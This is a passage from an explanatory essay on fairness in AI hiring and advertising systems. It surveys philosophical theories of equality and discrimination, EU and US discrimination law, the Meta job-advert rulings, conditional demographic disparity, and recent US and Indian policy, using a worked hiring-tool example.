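John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped much of the later debate, proposed fair equality of opportunity instead, under which people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, regardless of their parents' wealth. If group B has a base rate of 30% because its members went to worse schools, the unfairness is in the schools. Rawls was writing about the main institutions of a society, so the principle does not directly determine whom an employer should interview.

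Researchers in machine learning have nevertheless turned it into a rule for single decisions. Arif Khan and colleagues explain that these researchers assume talent and motivation are spread evenly across groups and conclude that every group should succeed at the same rate. To match the 50% rate of group A, the hiring tool would have to select 12 more people from group B. Only 6 of the unselected people in group B are qualified, so at least 6 of the 12 would be unqualified by the employer's definition.

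That is a strong objection, since an employer needs people who can do the work now, even if others could have done it after a better childhood. Arif Khan and colleagues accept the point and suggest a compromise. A company that needs only basic programming skills could give every applicant a short assignment, choose interviewees by lottery from those who pass, and train the people it hires. The company gets workers who meet its minimum, and the workers get a chance to develop skills that earlier disadvantage had denied some of them. This seems sensible where training is cheap, but it would not work for surgeons.

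*Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) warns that if researchers take their idea of fairness from Rawls, criticisms of Rawls may apply to their definitions too. One of these criticisms is that Rawls described an idealised society. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) makes a similar criticism of fairness measures, which compare the real world with patterns we might expect in a fair one. Imposing equal selection rates on two groups today would not necessarily make society more just, even though a just society might well have equal rates, because it would leave unequal schools as they are.

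### Compensating for unchosen disadvantage

Rawls's principle still allows people with more natural talent to get better jobs, although nobody chooses their talents. Luck egalitarians think the principle does not go far enough. They accept inequalities that result from people's free choices and informed gambles, but not those that result from brute luck, such as a disability from birth or the wealth of one's parents.

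Under luck egalitarianism, some practices are unfair even when they have no connection with protected characteristics. Binns discusses COMPAS, a US tool that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. It did not use race, but it did use information about crime in a person's family and neighbourhood. A luck egalitarian would object to using this information even if it had no correlation with race, because people do not choose their families. By the same reasoning, a hiring tool should not mark applicants down for growing up in a poor district.

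As a practical method, the economist John Roemer suggested comparing people only with others in similar circumstances. If the employer keeps its 138 interview places, treats group membership as the relevant circumstance and takes the top 46% of each group, it would interview 92 people from group A and 46 from group B, so eight places would move from A to B. Taking the same percentage of each group is an extra assumption, however. Arif Khan and colleagues note that Roemer's method does not specify how to compare the best people in one group with the best in another.

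They also doubt that anyone can separate luck from effort. Their example is a child from a circus family who has a gift for acrobatics and practises hard. The family sees this and gives the child more training, which encourages the child to practise even harder. Nobody could say how much of the resulting skill is the child's own doing. Roemer avoids dividing up any one person's skill, but somebody still has to decide which circumstances count.

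Anderson objects that luck egalitarians are too hard on people whose good choices leave them worse off. On the standard view, somebody who gives up paid work to look after a sick parent has no claim to compensation, because they chose to do so. On that view, a hiring tool could penalise the gap in that person's CV. Binns reports a reply by the philosophers Jens Thaysen and Andreas Albertsen, who distinguish between creating a disadvantage and deciding who bears it. On their account, the carer should not lose out, because they only took on part of the burden of the parent's illness and did not create it.

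The reply gives the right answer about carers, but an employer would have to find out why each applicant had a gap in their CV and judge whether the reason was good enough. Many applicants would find that degrading.

### Equal standing between people

Anderson views equality as a relation between people rather than a way of sharing out goods. In her view, a society is equal when nobody has to live as someone else's inferior and everyone has what they need to take part as a citizen among equals. Differences in income or position are acceptable as long as they do not undermine either condition.

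Under Anderson's principle, the gap in selection rates is neither fair nor unfair in itself. It would matter a great deal if group B were an ethnic minority that employers had long kept in badly paid work, but hardly at all if B consisted of graduates of a famous university with plenty of other offers. Rejected applicants also have a reason to complain if nobody will explain the decision or listen to their objections, even when the selection rates are equal.

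A single employer seldom changes the standing of a whole group, so almost any employer could say that its own tool does no harm. This excuse is weaker for software than for human recruiters because, as *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* notes, companies can use AI systems uniformly and on a large scale. If a hundred employers buy the same screening tool, an applicant whom it underrates may be unable to find work anywhere. The seller knows how many customers use the tool, so it can see this problem more easily than any single buyer can.

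A tool that rejects left-handed people for no reason is a harder case for the view that fairness is equal standing. The rejection is plainly unfair, even though left-handed people are not a subordinate class and one such rejection would not make them one. A defender of the view can say that the rejection is wrong because it is arbitrary, not because it is unequal. That seems right, but it means that fairness involves more than equal standing.

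### Levelling down and priority to the worst off

An employer could remove the gap in selection rates by interviewing 76 people from group A instead of 100 and leaving group B unchanged. Both rates would be 38%, but 24 people would lose an interview and nobody would gain one. If equality is good in itself, this change must be an improvement in at least one respect. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection, and many people find it decisive because they cannot see how a change that benefits nobody could be better in any way.

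A rule that requires only equality between groups can be met by making one group worse off without helping the other. This objection has less force when the number of places is fixed, since a place that one applicant loses goes to another. It is more serious for accuracy, since making a system less accurate for one group need not make it more accurate for another. Suppose speech recognition software gets 5% of words wrong for speakers with one accent and 15% for speakers with another. If a standard limited only the difference between these error rates, the provider could comply by making the software worse for the first group.

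The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that levelling down makes things fairer, but he holds that equality is one value among several, so a fairer outcome can still be much worse overall. The objection does not apply to all egalitarians. Binns draws on Parfit's distinction between people who think inequality is bad in itself and people who object to how it came about. The second group, whom Parfit calls deontic egalitarians, have no reason to welcome the loss of 24 interviews.

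Someone who cares about equal standing may even see levelling down as an insult. In the 1960s the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents swim together. Afterwards nobody had a public pool, but Black residents could clearly see that the city regarded them as inferior.

Parfit's alternative was the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well anyone else is doing. It gives the provider a reason to work on the 15% error rate first, at least if those speakers are worse off in general, but no reason to make the speech software worse for anybody. Rawls's difference principle is related but stricter, requiring social and economic inequalities to bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. In hiring, the priority view would favour reducing mistakes where they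 do the most damage, for example among people out of work for years, whichever group they belong to.

The weakness of the priority view is that it gives no reason to object to discrimination as such. If members of an ethnic minority were richer than other applicants, an employer who rejected them out of prejudice would be moving jobs to people who needed them more, which the view favors. The usual answer is to combine priority with other principles. Rawls ranked basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second and the difference principle third, so no gain for the poorest could justify closing jobs to a minority.

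Arif Khan and colleagues show why the liberties matter too. A background check might infer a disability from someone's membership of online groups. Even if the overall hiring figures looked fair, such checks would give people a reason to stop joining those groups or talking about their disability.

### What makes discrimination wrong

Theories of equality are mostly about how people fare or stand in relation to one another, so they do not fully explain how an employer wrongs a particular person by rejecting them for their ethnic origin. Binns begins with accounts on which the wrong lies in the decision-maker's hostility towards one group or preference for another. Because software has no such attitudes, on these accounts an algorithm cannot itself discriminate wrongfully, but its designers can if they build in their prejudices or negligently overlook the results.

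Another suggestion is that discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals. An employer who rejects a smoker because smokers are on average less productive judges that person by what other smokers do. But the legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that a test score is also a generalisation. It predicts how someone will work from how other people with similar scores have worked. If every selection method generalises, generalising cannot be what makes discrimination wrong.

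Three more recent accounts do not depend on either idea. Deborah Hellman, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which happens when someone with some power over them treats them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans depends on its meaning in a particular society, not on anyone's intent. It would be odd for an employer to ask applicants whose surnames begin with A to M to use a separate entrance, but asking Black applicants to do so would be demeaning because of the history of segregation.

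Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that the wrong of discrimination is a failure to take someone seriously as a person. This disrespect can mean giving someone's interests less weight than other people's, or ignoring available and relevant evidence of how they have shaped their life through their choices. The requirement to consider such evidence is a more careful version of the demand to treat people as individuals. It allows generalisations, but not when they lead someone to disregard what the person has done.

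Sophia Moreau argues in *Faces of Inequality* (2020) that discrimination can wrong people in several ways. It can subordinate them. It can deprive them of the freedom to make decisions about their lives without constantly having to treat their ethnic origin or sex as a burden. It can also deny them a basic good, meaning something they need to be, and be seen as, equals in their society. An organisation can do any of these things unintentionally.

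These accounts agree about an employer who openly refuses to hire members of a minority, but they disagree when the harm is accidental. Suppose a hiring tool gives lower scores to CVs in a certain file format because a few past employees who had used that format happened to leave early. By coincidence, the format comes from a free program popular with one ethnic minority. Nobody at the company knows this, and the tool rejects many members of the minority who would have done the job well.

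| Account | Is the company's use of the tool wrongful discrimination? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state | No, since nobody is hostile or prejudiced | Someone notices the pattern and ignores it |
| Demeaning (Hellman) | Probably not, since a file format has no message about anyone's worth | The tool uses surnames instead |
| Disrespect (Eidelson) | Not if the company took reasonable care | The company did not check because it cared little about the minority |
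| Freedoms and standing (Moreau) | Possibly, if the tool shuts people out of work | Few employers use it and other jobs are easy to find |

Moreau's account best fits the rejected applicants' complaint, since they lose the same jobs whatever anyone knew or intended. But it makes a company responsible for a wrong it could not have foreseen, and some people will prefer to call this bad luck that the company ought to put right. Neither view makes the tool acceptable. Binns points out that even if an algorithm's effects do not count as discrimination, they can still be unfair on other grounds.

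Much of the disagreement disappears once the company learns that the file format excludes a minority. If it keeps using the tool, it knowingly gives those applicants' interests too little weight, which is disrespect in Eidelson's sense. Continuing to use it may also demean them, and defenders of mental-state accounts now have an attitude to criticise. This is a good argument for requiring companies to test for differences between groups, because people who disagree about whether a company that doesn't know of the exclusion does wrong can agree about what it owes applicants after the test.

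Most real proxies are less accidental than a file format. If landlords kept a minority in districts with poor transport, a postcode may predict who leaves a job early. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Binns quotes, argues that statistical facts often depend on how people choose to act, so nobody can simply take them for granted when justifying a policy. Even if the postcode predicts accurately, there is still the question of whose choices made it accurate.

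### One principle or several

The case for building a standard on a single principle is mainly practical. People use standards to compare products, and two auditors who examine the same tool should reach the same result. They will not if one applies formal equality of opportunity, which the hiring tool comes close to satisfying, and the other requires equal selection rates, which it does not produce. Worse, a company that can choose its own principle will be tempted to choose one its product already satisfies.

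Pluralists answer that no single principle is right for everything. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that different goods belong to different "spheres of justice", each with its own logic. Binns uses tests as an example. We accept tests for jobs because we think jobs should go to people who can do them. But a test for voters would be wrong even if everyone had an equal chance to take it, because the right to vote should not depend on talent or effort. At airport security, searching no group more than others may be important for social solidarity, even if the groups differ in risk.

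Arif Khan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what a decision is for. A bank mainly needs to know whether an applicant will repay a loan, so formal equality of opportunity fits fairly well. A university offers people a chance to develop their abilities, so it has more reason to consider applicants' potential and the obstacles they have faced.

Values also differ between cultures. In *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI*, Lewis, Hogan and colleagues (2020) expect the world's variety of value systems to limit any standard that needs consensus on values. They mention Confucian ethics and the African tradition of Ubuntu, which both put more emphasis on relationships and community than most AI guidelines, which are based on individual rights. They also note that IEEE acknowledges its principles may lean towards Western ethics.

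A company can also use more than one principle in the same product. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues (2023) imagine a recruiter whose search returns 80 men and 20 women. If women make up 20% of the qualified people, equal treatment supports the result, while a concern for past barriers might support showing more women. LinkedIn's approach is to have the AI model treat equally qualified people equally and to pursue wider equity through the rest of the product, for example by telling recruiters that women are underrepresented in their search. The company admits that equal treatment alone may preserve the status quo.

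The pluralists have the stronger argument about fairness itself. The voting example is hard to answer, and each of the principles above leads to a clearly wrong result in some cases when applied alone. But Walzer's pluralism does not support letting each company choose its own principle. If the right principle depends on the good being distributed, then a company that sells hiring tools is no freer to choose than an election official is. A standard based on this view would specify which principle applies to jobs, which to loans and which to medical care, and it would be more demanding than a general standard that leaves the choice open.

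A standard limited to hiring would still be difficult to write, because people disagree about what kind of good a job is. Some see it as a reward for being qualified, and others see it as one of the main ways people become qualified. A committee writing such a standard would have fewer principles to choose from, but it would still have to choose between these two.

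## Discrimination law and government policy as sources of values

A committee that cannot agree on what fairness requires in hiring could take its answer from the law. Legislatures have decided which characteristics deserve protection, and courts have spent decades working out which reasons can excuse a difference between groups. Companies have to obey those decisions whatever a standard contains. A committee of experts, many of them from industry, also has a weaker claim to settle moral questions than an elected parliament.

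ISO and IEC drafters cannot copy legal requirements into a standard, but they can borrow the law's list of protected groups, the comparisons it requires and the justifications it accepts. This would settle the difficult questions only as far as the law is definite about them.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in EU law

Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A company that refuses to hire a woman because she is a woman discriminates directly. Its intentions make no difference, as Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fairness in Agreement With European Values*.

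Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage and has no objective justification. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that hires only people taller than 180 cm. The rule doesn't mention sex, but it excludes far more women than men. Most cases of algorithmic discrimination are likely to be indirect, because developers seldom tell a system to prefer one sex or ethnic group.

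Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground, including sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, religion or belief, political opinion, membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability, age or sexual orientation. The directives that create detailed duties for employers and businesses are narrower. They protect people from discrimination based on sex or ethnic origin both at work and in access to goods and services, but cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work. Member states can go further, and *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the law as only partly harmonised even within the EU.

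A landlord's screening tool that marked people down for their political opinions would use a ground listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, but no EU equality directive would forbid it. According to Napolitano, the draft European standard on bias requires providers to start from the Article 21 grounds when they look for groups at risk. They would therefore have to examine some differences that may be legal.

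The justification test is the part of EU law that comes closest to a theory of fairness. Suppose group B in the hiring example is an ethnic minority, and one of its members complains that the tool selects 38% of group B and 50% of group A. If a court accepts this as evidence of a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that the tool is a suitable way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as hiring people who can do the job. A tool that is right about 80% of applicants is probably suitable. The employer must also show that no less harmful method would work and that the aim is important enough to justify the harm. If a supplier offered an equally accurate tool with a smaller gap in selection rates, the employer would probably lose.

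Direct discrimination is much harder to justify. Except in age cases, where the law is more permissive, an employer generally needs to rely on one of a few specific exceptions, such as when the job really requires a particular characteristic.

The test resembles formal equality of opportunity, but it also requires the employer to look for a way to choose the most qualified people while excluding fewer members of the disadvantaged group.

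### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law

The main US statute on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. An employer is liable for disparate treatment if it makes a decision because of someone's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The plaintiff has to prove that the characteristic was a reason for the decision, but doesn't have to prove hostility.

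The doctrine of disparate impact comes from a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white ones, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to job performance. The court held that they were unlawful even without an intention to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A worker first has to show that a particular practice has a disparate impact. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. An employer that shows this still loses if it refuses to adopt an equally useful alternative with less impact.

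The US doctrine of disparate impact is close to the EU test, but Americans have been more willing to attach numbers to it. US agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to judge when a difference in selection rates deserves attention. The doctrine also has a weaker foundation, because the Supreme Court decided in 1976 that the Constitution forbids only purposeful discrimination by government. Disparate impact therefore depends on statutes and on officials willing to enforce them.

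### Adjusting a system by group

Both bodies of law allow a company to measure its results by group and give it reasons to do so, but they are much stricter about using group membership to change a decision.

In the United States, the 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different pass marks, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A screening tool's score would probably count as a test score, so an employer could not lower the pass mark for group B to raise its selection rate to 50%.

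Discarding a tool because of its results is risky too. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The court did allow employers to consider, before using a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair chance. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by comparing several candidate models before release, and choosing an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups, than by changing results afterwards.

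EU law leaves somewhat more room for positive action. In 1995 the Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In 1997 it accepted a similar rule that let the employer consider an individual man's circumstances. In 2000 it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified candidate. By analogy, an employer could use a preference to break ties if a person looked at each case, but software that automatically added points for group membership would be hard to defend. Taking the top 46% of each group, as in the earlier example of Roemer's method, would probably be unlawful in both the EU and the United States.

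The law is less clear about adjustments inside a model. A developer might use ethnic origin during training to reduce group differences, then remove it so that the finished system applies the same rule to everybody. This could be seen as good test design or as a group preference built in during training. TS 12791 lists such techniques without comment, so its users have to find out which ones courts would accept.

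### The Facebook job adverts

Two rulings on job adverts on Facebook show how equality bodies apply the European test to an algorithm. Both arose from an experiment by the campaign group Global Witness, which paid Facebook to show adverts for real vacancies in 2022 and 2023. Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, describes the method in an interview in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). The group took the vacancies from the job site Indeed, used gender-neutral wording and pictures, and checked the results after about a week. It didn't ask for an audience of either sex and left Facebook's delivery system to choose who would see each advert.

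*Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) lists the countries in the experiments as the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. The British figures below come from Global Witness and the French ones from Napolitano. The combined figures are in MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

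| Where | Job advertised | Who saw the advert |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Mechanic | 96% men |
| United Kingdom | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| United Kingdom | Pilot | 75% men |
| United Kingdom | Psychologist | 77% women |
| France | Mechanic | 6% women |
| France | Preschool teacher | 93% women |
| Countries tested, combined | Stereotypically male jobs | 90.9% men |
| Countries tested, combined | Stereotypically female jobs | 78.6% women |

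These are shares of an audience, so their meaning depends on how many men and women Facebook could have reached. If it could have reached equal numbers of each, a woman in France was about 13 times as likely as a man to see the advert for a preschool teacher. A moderate difference in the number of male and female users would not explain a gap that large.

Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, sets out the reasoning behind the Institute's ruling of 18 February 2025. Showing job adverts is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, must not discriminate in providing it. The experiment created a presumption of indirect gender discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute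 also found that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to take measures to neutralise it.

Meta acknowledged that the algorithm can use data on gender, but disputed that the Netherlands had jurisdiction over the company. The complainants had also alleged age discrimination, because some age groups saw the adverts more than others, but the Institute did not find any. The ruling is not binding, though lawyers told Dotto that a court would have to consider it.

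France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* reports that the watchdog found indirect discrimination based on sex and recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory. The company had three months to report what it had done. Meta disagreed and said it was considering its options.

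According to Napolitano, Meta defended itself in France by arguing that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in an advert. The company compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine rather than a gardening magazine.

The comparison works fairly well for running shoes but less well for jobs. Anyone can buy a sports magazine, but a woman on Facebook cannot choose to see the job adverts for mechanics that the system shows to men, and she doesn't know they exist. The system also learns from clicks, and a person's interest in an advert, or the past interest of people like them, is poor evidence of whether they could do the job. Bannor makes a similar point about qualifications.

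Even if reaching interested people is a legitimate aim, Meta would have to show that no less discriminatory method could achieve it. That would be difficult, because Meta had already agreed to use one in the United States. The Justice Department had sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act over demographic skews in the delivery of housing adverts. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the settlement, in which Meta promised a Variance Reduction System for housing, employment and credit adverts. The system continuously compares the people who see an advert with the audience eligible to see it, initially by gender and race and later also by age. If too many men are seeing an advert, the system changes the bidding to slow delivery to men or speed up delivery to women.

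The US settlement produced something like a performance requirement, while the Dutch body described a duty to monitor and correct. The US system also shows that there can be little difference between adjusting by group and not doing so. It does not explicitly use demographic attributes when it places a bid, but if it works, the effect is the same as if it did.

The Dutch body's decision to call the discrimination indirect is a little surprising, since gender could be one of the inputs. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers are too quick to classify algorithmic discrimination as indirect. The classification matters because a company can defend indirect discrimination by pointing to its business aims, but can rarely defend direct discrimination that way. Two testers who took their values from the same law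 could therefore disagree about whether Meta's efficiency argument was relevant.

### Why EU equality law resists automation

The figures for mechanics and preschool teachers were so lopsided that nobody needed an exact threshold. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) covers the many less obvious cases. It argues that EU equality law depends too much on context to be turned into a fixed test, and shows why by going through what a claimant has to establish.

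A claimant has to identify a disadvantaged group and another group to compare it with. Courts have had to decide whether part-time workers are comparable to full-time workers, and whether therapists do the same work as pharmacists, and their answers are hard to predict. When a Danish lender asked for extra identification because of a customer's country of birth, the Court of Justice refused to treat country of birth as a proxy for ethnic origin and insisted on a specific comparison rather than a general one. A Swedish court was more willing to generalise. It accepted that a requirement to speak Swedish could disadvantage everyone who was not Swedish, although it found the requirement justified. Courts might therefore disagree about whether a tester can use birthplace as a proxy for ethnic origin.

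The disadvantage also has to be large enough. Wachter and colleagues collect the Court of Justice's phrases for this, such as "considerably more", "far more" and "almost exclusively women". The court rarely gives numbers, but it found 80% sufficient in one case where most of those affected were women, and it accepted figures of about 87% to 89% in others. One of its advocates general, who advise the judges, thought 60% would probably be too low. A smaller difference may be enough if it has lasted a long time, and the European Court of Human Rights has accepted weaker figures when the group was a minority such as the Roma.

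Proving discrimination raises further problems. The Court of Justice rejected figures about part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied to all of Germany, while a German court accepted figures for Bavaria because the rule applied only there. Courts often need no statistics, as when the state of Hesse gave preference to job applicants who had done military service, which everyone knew was compulsory only for men. Claimants also don't always need to identify a victim. In one case, an employer's announcement that it would not hire immigrants was enough, since it was likely to put people off applying. In other cases, the court held that employers did not have to give claimants data about colleagues or competitors.

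Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as deliberate and mostly good. It lets judges consider a country's history and the seriousness of the harm. A developer who chose a fairness measure and a threshold and built them into software would be making decisions that the law reserves for courts.

They also see a danger in leaving things as they are. People usually bring discrimination cases because something looks wrong, like a sign on a door or a remark in an interview. An algorithm may give them no such signal. And as long as the law has no standard way to measure a difference, companies that want to discriminate can pick the measure that makes them look best.

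### Conditional demographic disparity

Their answer is to standardise the evidence and leave the judgement to the courts. They propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people who received the unfavourable decision with its share of those who received the favourable one:

disparity for group B = (B's share of those rejected) − (B's share of those selected)

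A positive result means that group B is over-represented among the rejected. A figure for the rejected alone can mislead, because a rejected pool that is 80% women means little if women also made up 80% of those selected. Wachter and colleagues believe that comparing both outcomes fits what the Court of Justice has treated as the best form of statistical evidence.

"Conditional" means the tester repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way. Here are the results for the hiring tool, first for everyone and then by qualification.

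| Applicants compared | Group B's share of the rejected | Group B's share of the selected | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62 of 162 (38.3%) | 38 of 138 (27.5%) | Just under 11 points |
| Qualified | 6 of 26 (23.1%) | 24 of 104 (23.1%) | 0 |
| Unqualified | 56 of 136 (41.2%) | 14 of 34 (41.2%) | 0 |

The disparity disappears once the tester takes qualifications into account. An employer would present the lower rows as proof that the tool is fair. A lawyer for group B might reply that the employer's definition of "qualified" gives credit for unpaid internships, which few people in group B could afford, so separating applicants by qualification hides the disadvantage instead of explaining it. The measure makes this disagreement easier to see, but someone still has to decide which conditions are legitimate. A judge would decide in court, while a company following a standard would usually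 decide for itself.

Each extra condition also divides the applicants into smaller groups, and with only 300 people, these soon become too small to tell a real difference from chance.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues used conditional demographic disparity to assess classifiers trained on three well-known datasets, about reoffending, income and law students. They trained the classifiers with a technique that pushes a model towards equal selection rates. The technique performed differently on each dataset, and they concluded that whether a system is legally fair depends on the case and the justification. This supports the view that no single correction will satisfy the law everywhere. It is limited evidence about EU law, however, because all three datasets describe people in the United States and no court had ruled on any of the decisions.

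Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues are more hopeful about standardising the choice of measure. They discuss the Fairness Compass, a decision tree that developers can follow from an ethical principle to a fairness measure. They think a tool like this could make the choice easier to document and audit, as long as people who know the context can refine it. It would help an auditor see why a company chose a measure, but a court would not have to accept the choice.

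Wachter and colleagues argue convincingly against letting software certify its own legality. Their argument is not a reason to avoid standard tests, and they don't present it as one. A standard could require every provider to report the disparity across all applicants, report it again under each condition the provider considers relevant, and justify those conditions. This would at least give rejected applicants evidence to present in court.

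### How US federal policy changed

Government policy is another possible source of values, and it is usually easier to use than case law. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that Congress had asked for. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, one of which is "fair – with harmful bias managed". NIST connects fairness with equality and equity, and warns that a system can give balanced results across groups and still be unfair, for example because people with disabilities cannot use it. Like NIST's earlier publication on bias, the framework covers systemic bias. It leaves organisations to decide how much risk to accept.

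In March 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget made some of this compulsory for federal agencies by requiring them to look for and mitigate algorithmic discrimination in systems that affect people's rights. President Trump revoked the previous administration's main order on AI in January 2025, and the budget office replaced its 2024 instructions in April.

Later that April, Trump signed an order called *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to give its enforcement a low priority. The rationale is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will hire by race to avoid it, which is itself discrimination. The New Haven case shows that this can happen. Opponents reply that requirements like Duke Power's would survive if workers had to prove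 a discriminatory motive, and the problem is worse with software because there is often no motive to prove.

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. On the same day Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires the large language models agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures.

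The budget office's December 2025 procurement guidance requires agencies to put the two principles into contracts for language models and to get enough documentation from suppliers to judge whether a model complies. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. Also in December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

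The 2025 order on language models does not govern hiring tools. Both it and the 2023 framework call for unbiased AI, but the meaning of "bias" changed between them. A developer who ignored an inherited disadvantage might have failed to manage bias under the framework, whereas one who tries to correct for such a disadvantage in a language model's answers risks being accused of introducing bias under the order.

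The orders did not repeal the 1991 amendments to Title VII, which only Congress can do. A supplier of hiring tools in late 2026 therefore has to deal with a federal government hostile to disparate-impact claims, a statute that lets rejected applicants bring them, and states with their own rules. California's employment regulations, for example, have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. A standards committee that wanted to tell suppliers to follow US policy would have to specify whose policy it meant.

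### India's standard for rating fairness

India's government, by contrast, has published a fairness standard itself. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of the Department of Telecommunications, issued TEC 57050 in 2023 as a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. An assessor first examines the risk of bias, then chooses fairness measures and thresholds, and then tests the system against them.

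In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) treat the Indian standard as an example of how to connect law with practice. Agarwal works for the same department, so this is an insider's assessment. In their scheme, governments set general duties, and standards bodies translate them into requirements and test procedures. Researchers and companies then develop tools for the tests, and auditors certify the results. Agarwal and Nene complain that laws such as the EU's AI Act may require fairness without specifying the methods or benchmarks for checking it.

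The gap they see is close to what Wachter and colleagues defend as flexibility. Unlike a body of court decisions, a rating lets a government department compare two products before buying one. But a rating also combines different kinds of unfairness in one result, so someone has to decide how much each should count. If a system works equally well for women and men but badly for members of a lower caste, its rating will depend on that decision as well as on the measurements.

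The choice of groups to test for bias depends on the country, as caste shows. India's constitution names caste among the grounds on which the state may not discriminate. Article 21 of the EU Charter does not, although a court might treat caste as a form of social origin or birth, which are listed. A European tester using the EU list could easily overlook caste, even in a product used by Indian applicants.

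### What a standard gains and loses by following the law

A standard that draws its values from discrimination law mainly gains authority. If a company objects to testing its product for effects on disabled people, the committee can point to a legislature's decision instead of defending its own moral opinion. The law also provides a useful order of questions: who is worse off, compared with whom, for what purpose, and whether there was a less harmful way. TS 12791 accepts purely technical reasons, but a standard that borrowed the European justification test would require organisations to explain why their purpose was worth the disadvantage and what alternatives they had tried.

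Discrimination law is fairly clear about which groups to examine and about crude adjustments such as separate pass marks. It is much less clear about how large a difference between groups may be, so a committee that wants a threshold still has to choose one and take responsibility for it.

Following a standard can also give companies a false sense of security. A company that follows a harmonised European standard on bias would be presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements, but not those of the equality directives, so it could comply with every clause and still lose a discrimination case brought by a rejected applicant.

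A more serious loss is that a standard restricted to protected characteristics can miss harms that are legal. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues point out that algorithms can disadvantage people who share a trait that no equality law protects, and who may never find out that they form a group. Suppose a hiring tool gives low scores to people who apply late at night, because past employees who did so tended to leave the job early. Many of those people may have a second job or small children. If they are not mostly women, or mostly from one ethnic group, they may have no claim under discrimination law. They would still have a reasonable complaint under most of the moral principles in the previous section, and the open definition of an at-risk group in TS 12791 at least allows a provider to notice them.

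International committees also have to deal with laws that differ between countries and change over time. They could partly address this by treating the law as a minimum. A standard might require each provider to list the laws it has applied, with their dates, and then to look for serious disadvantages that those laws do not cover. The record would show when a provider had relied on a rule that a government later withdrew. It would not help a company that sells one hiring tool in Germany, India and the United States and finds that a correction permitted in one country is unlawful in another. That company would have to sell different versions, or change the tool in a way that applies the same rule to every applicant and still narrows the gap between groups.

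## Turning a principle into a fairness measure

A company that has chosen a moral principle, or taken one from the law, must still turn it into something a tester can calculate. Suppose the principle is that equally qualified applicants should have equal chances. The company then has to define "qualified", for example as able to do the job well. Nobody can observe this ability in an application, so the company also needs an observable stand-in, perhaps the ratings that managers gave past employees after a year. It can write a formula only after these steps, such as one that compares what share of each group's highly rated people the tool would have selected.

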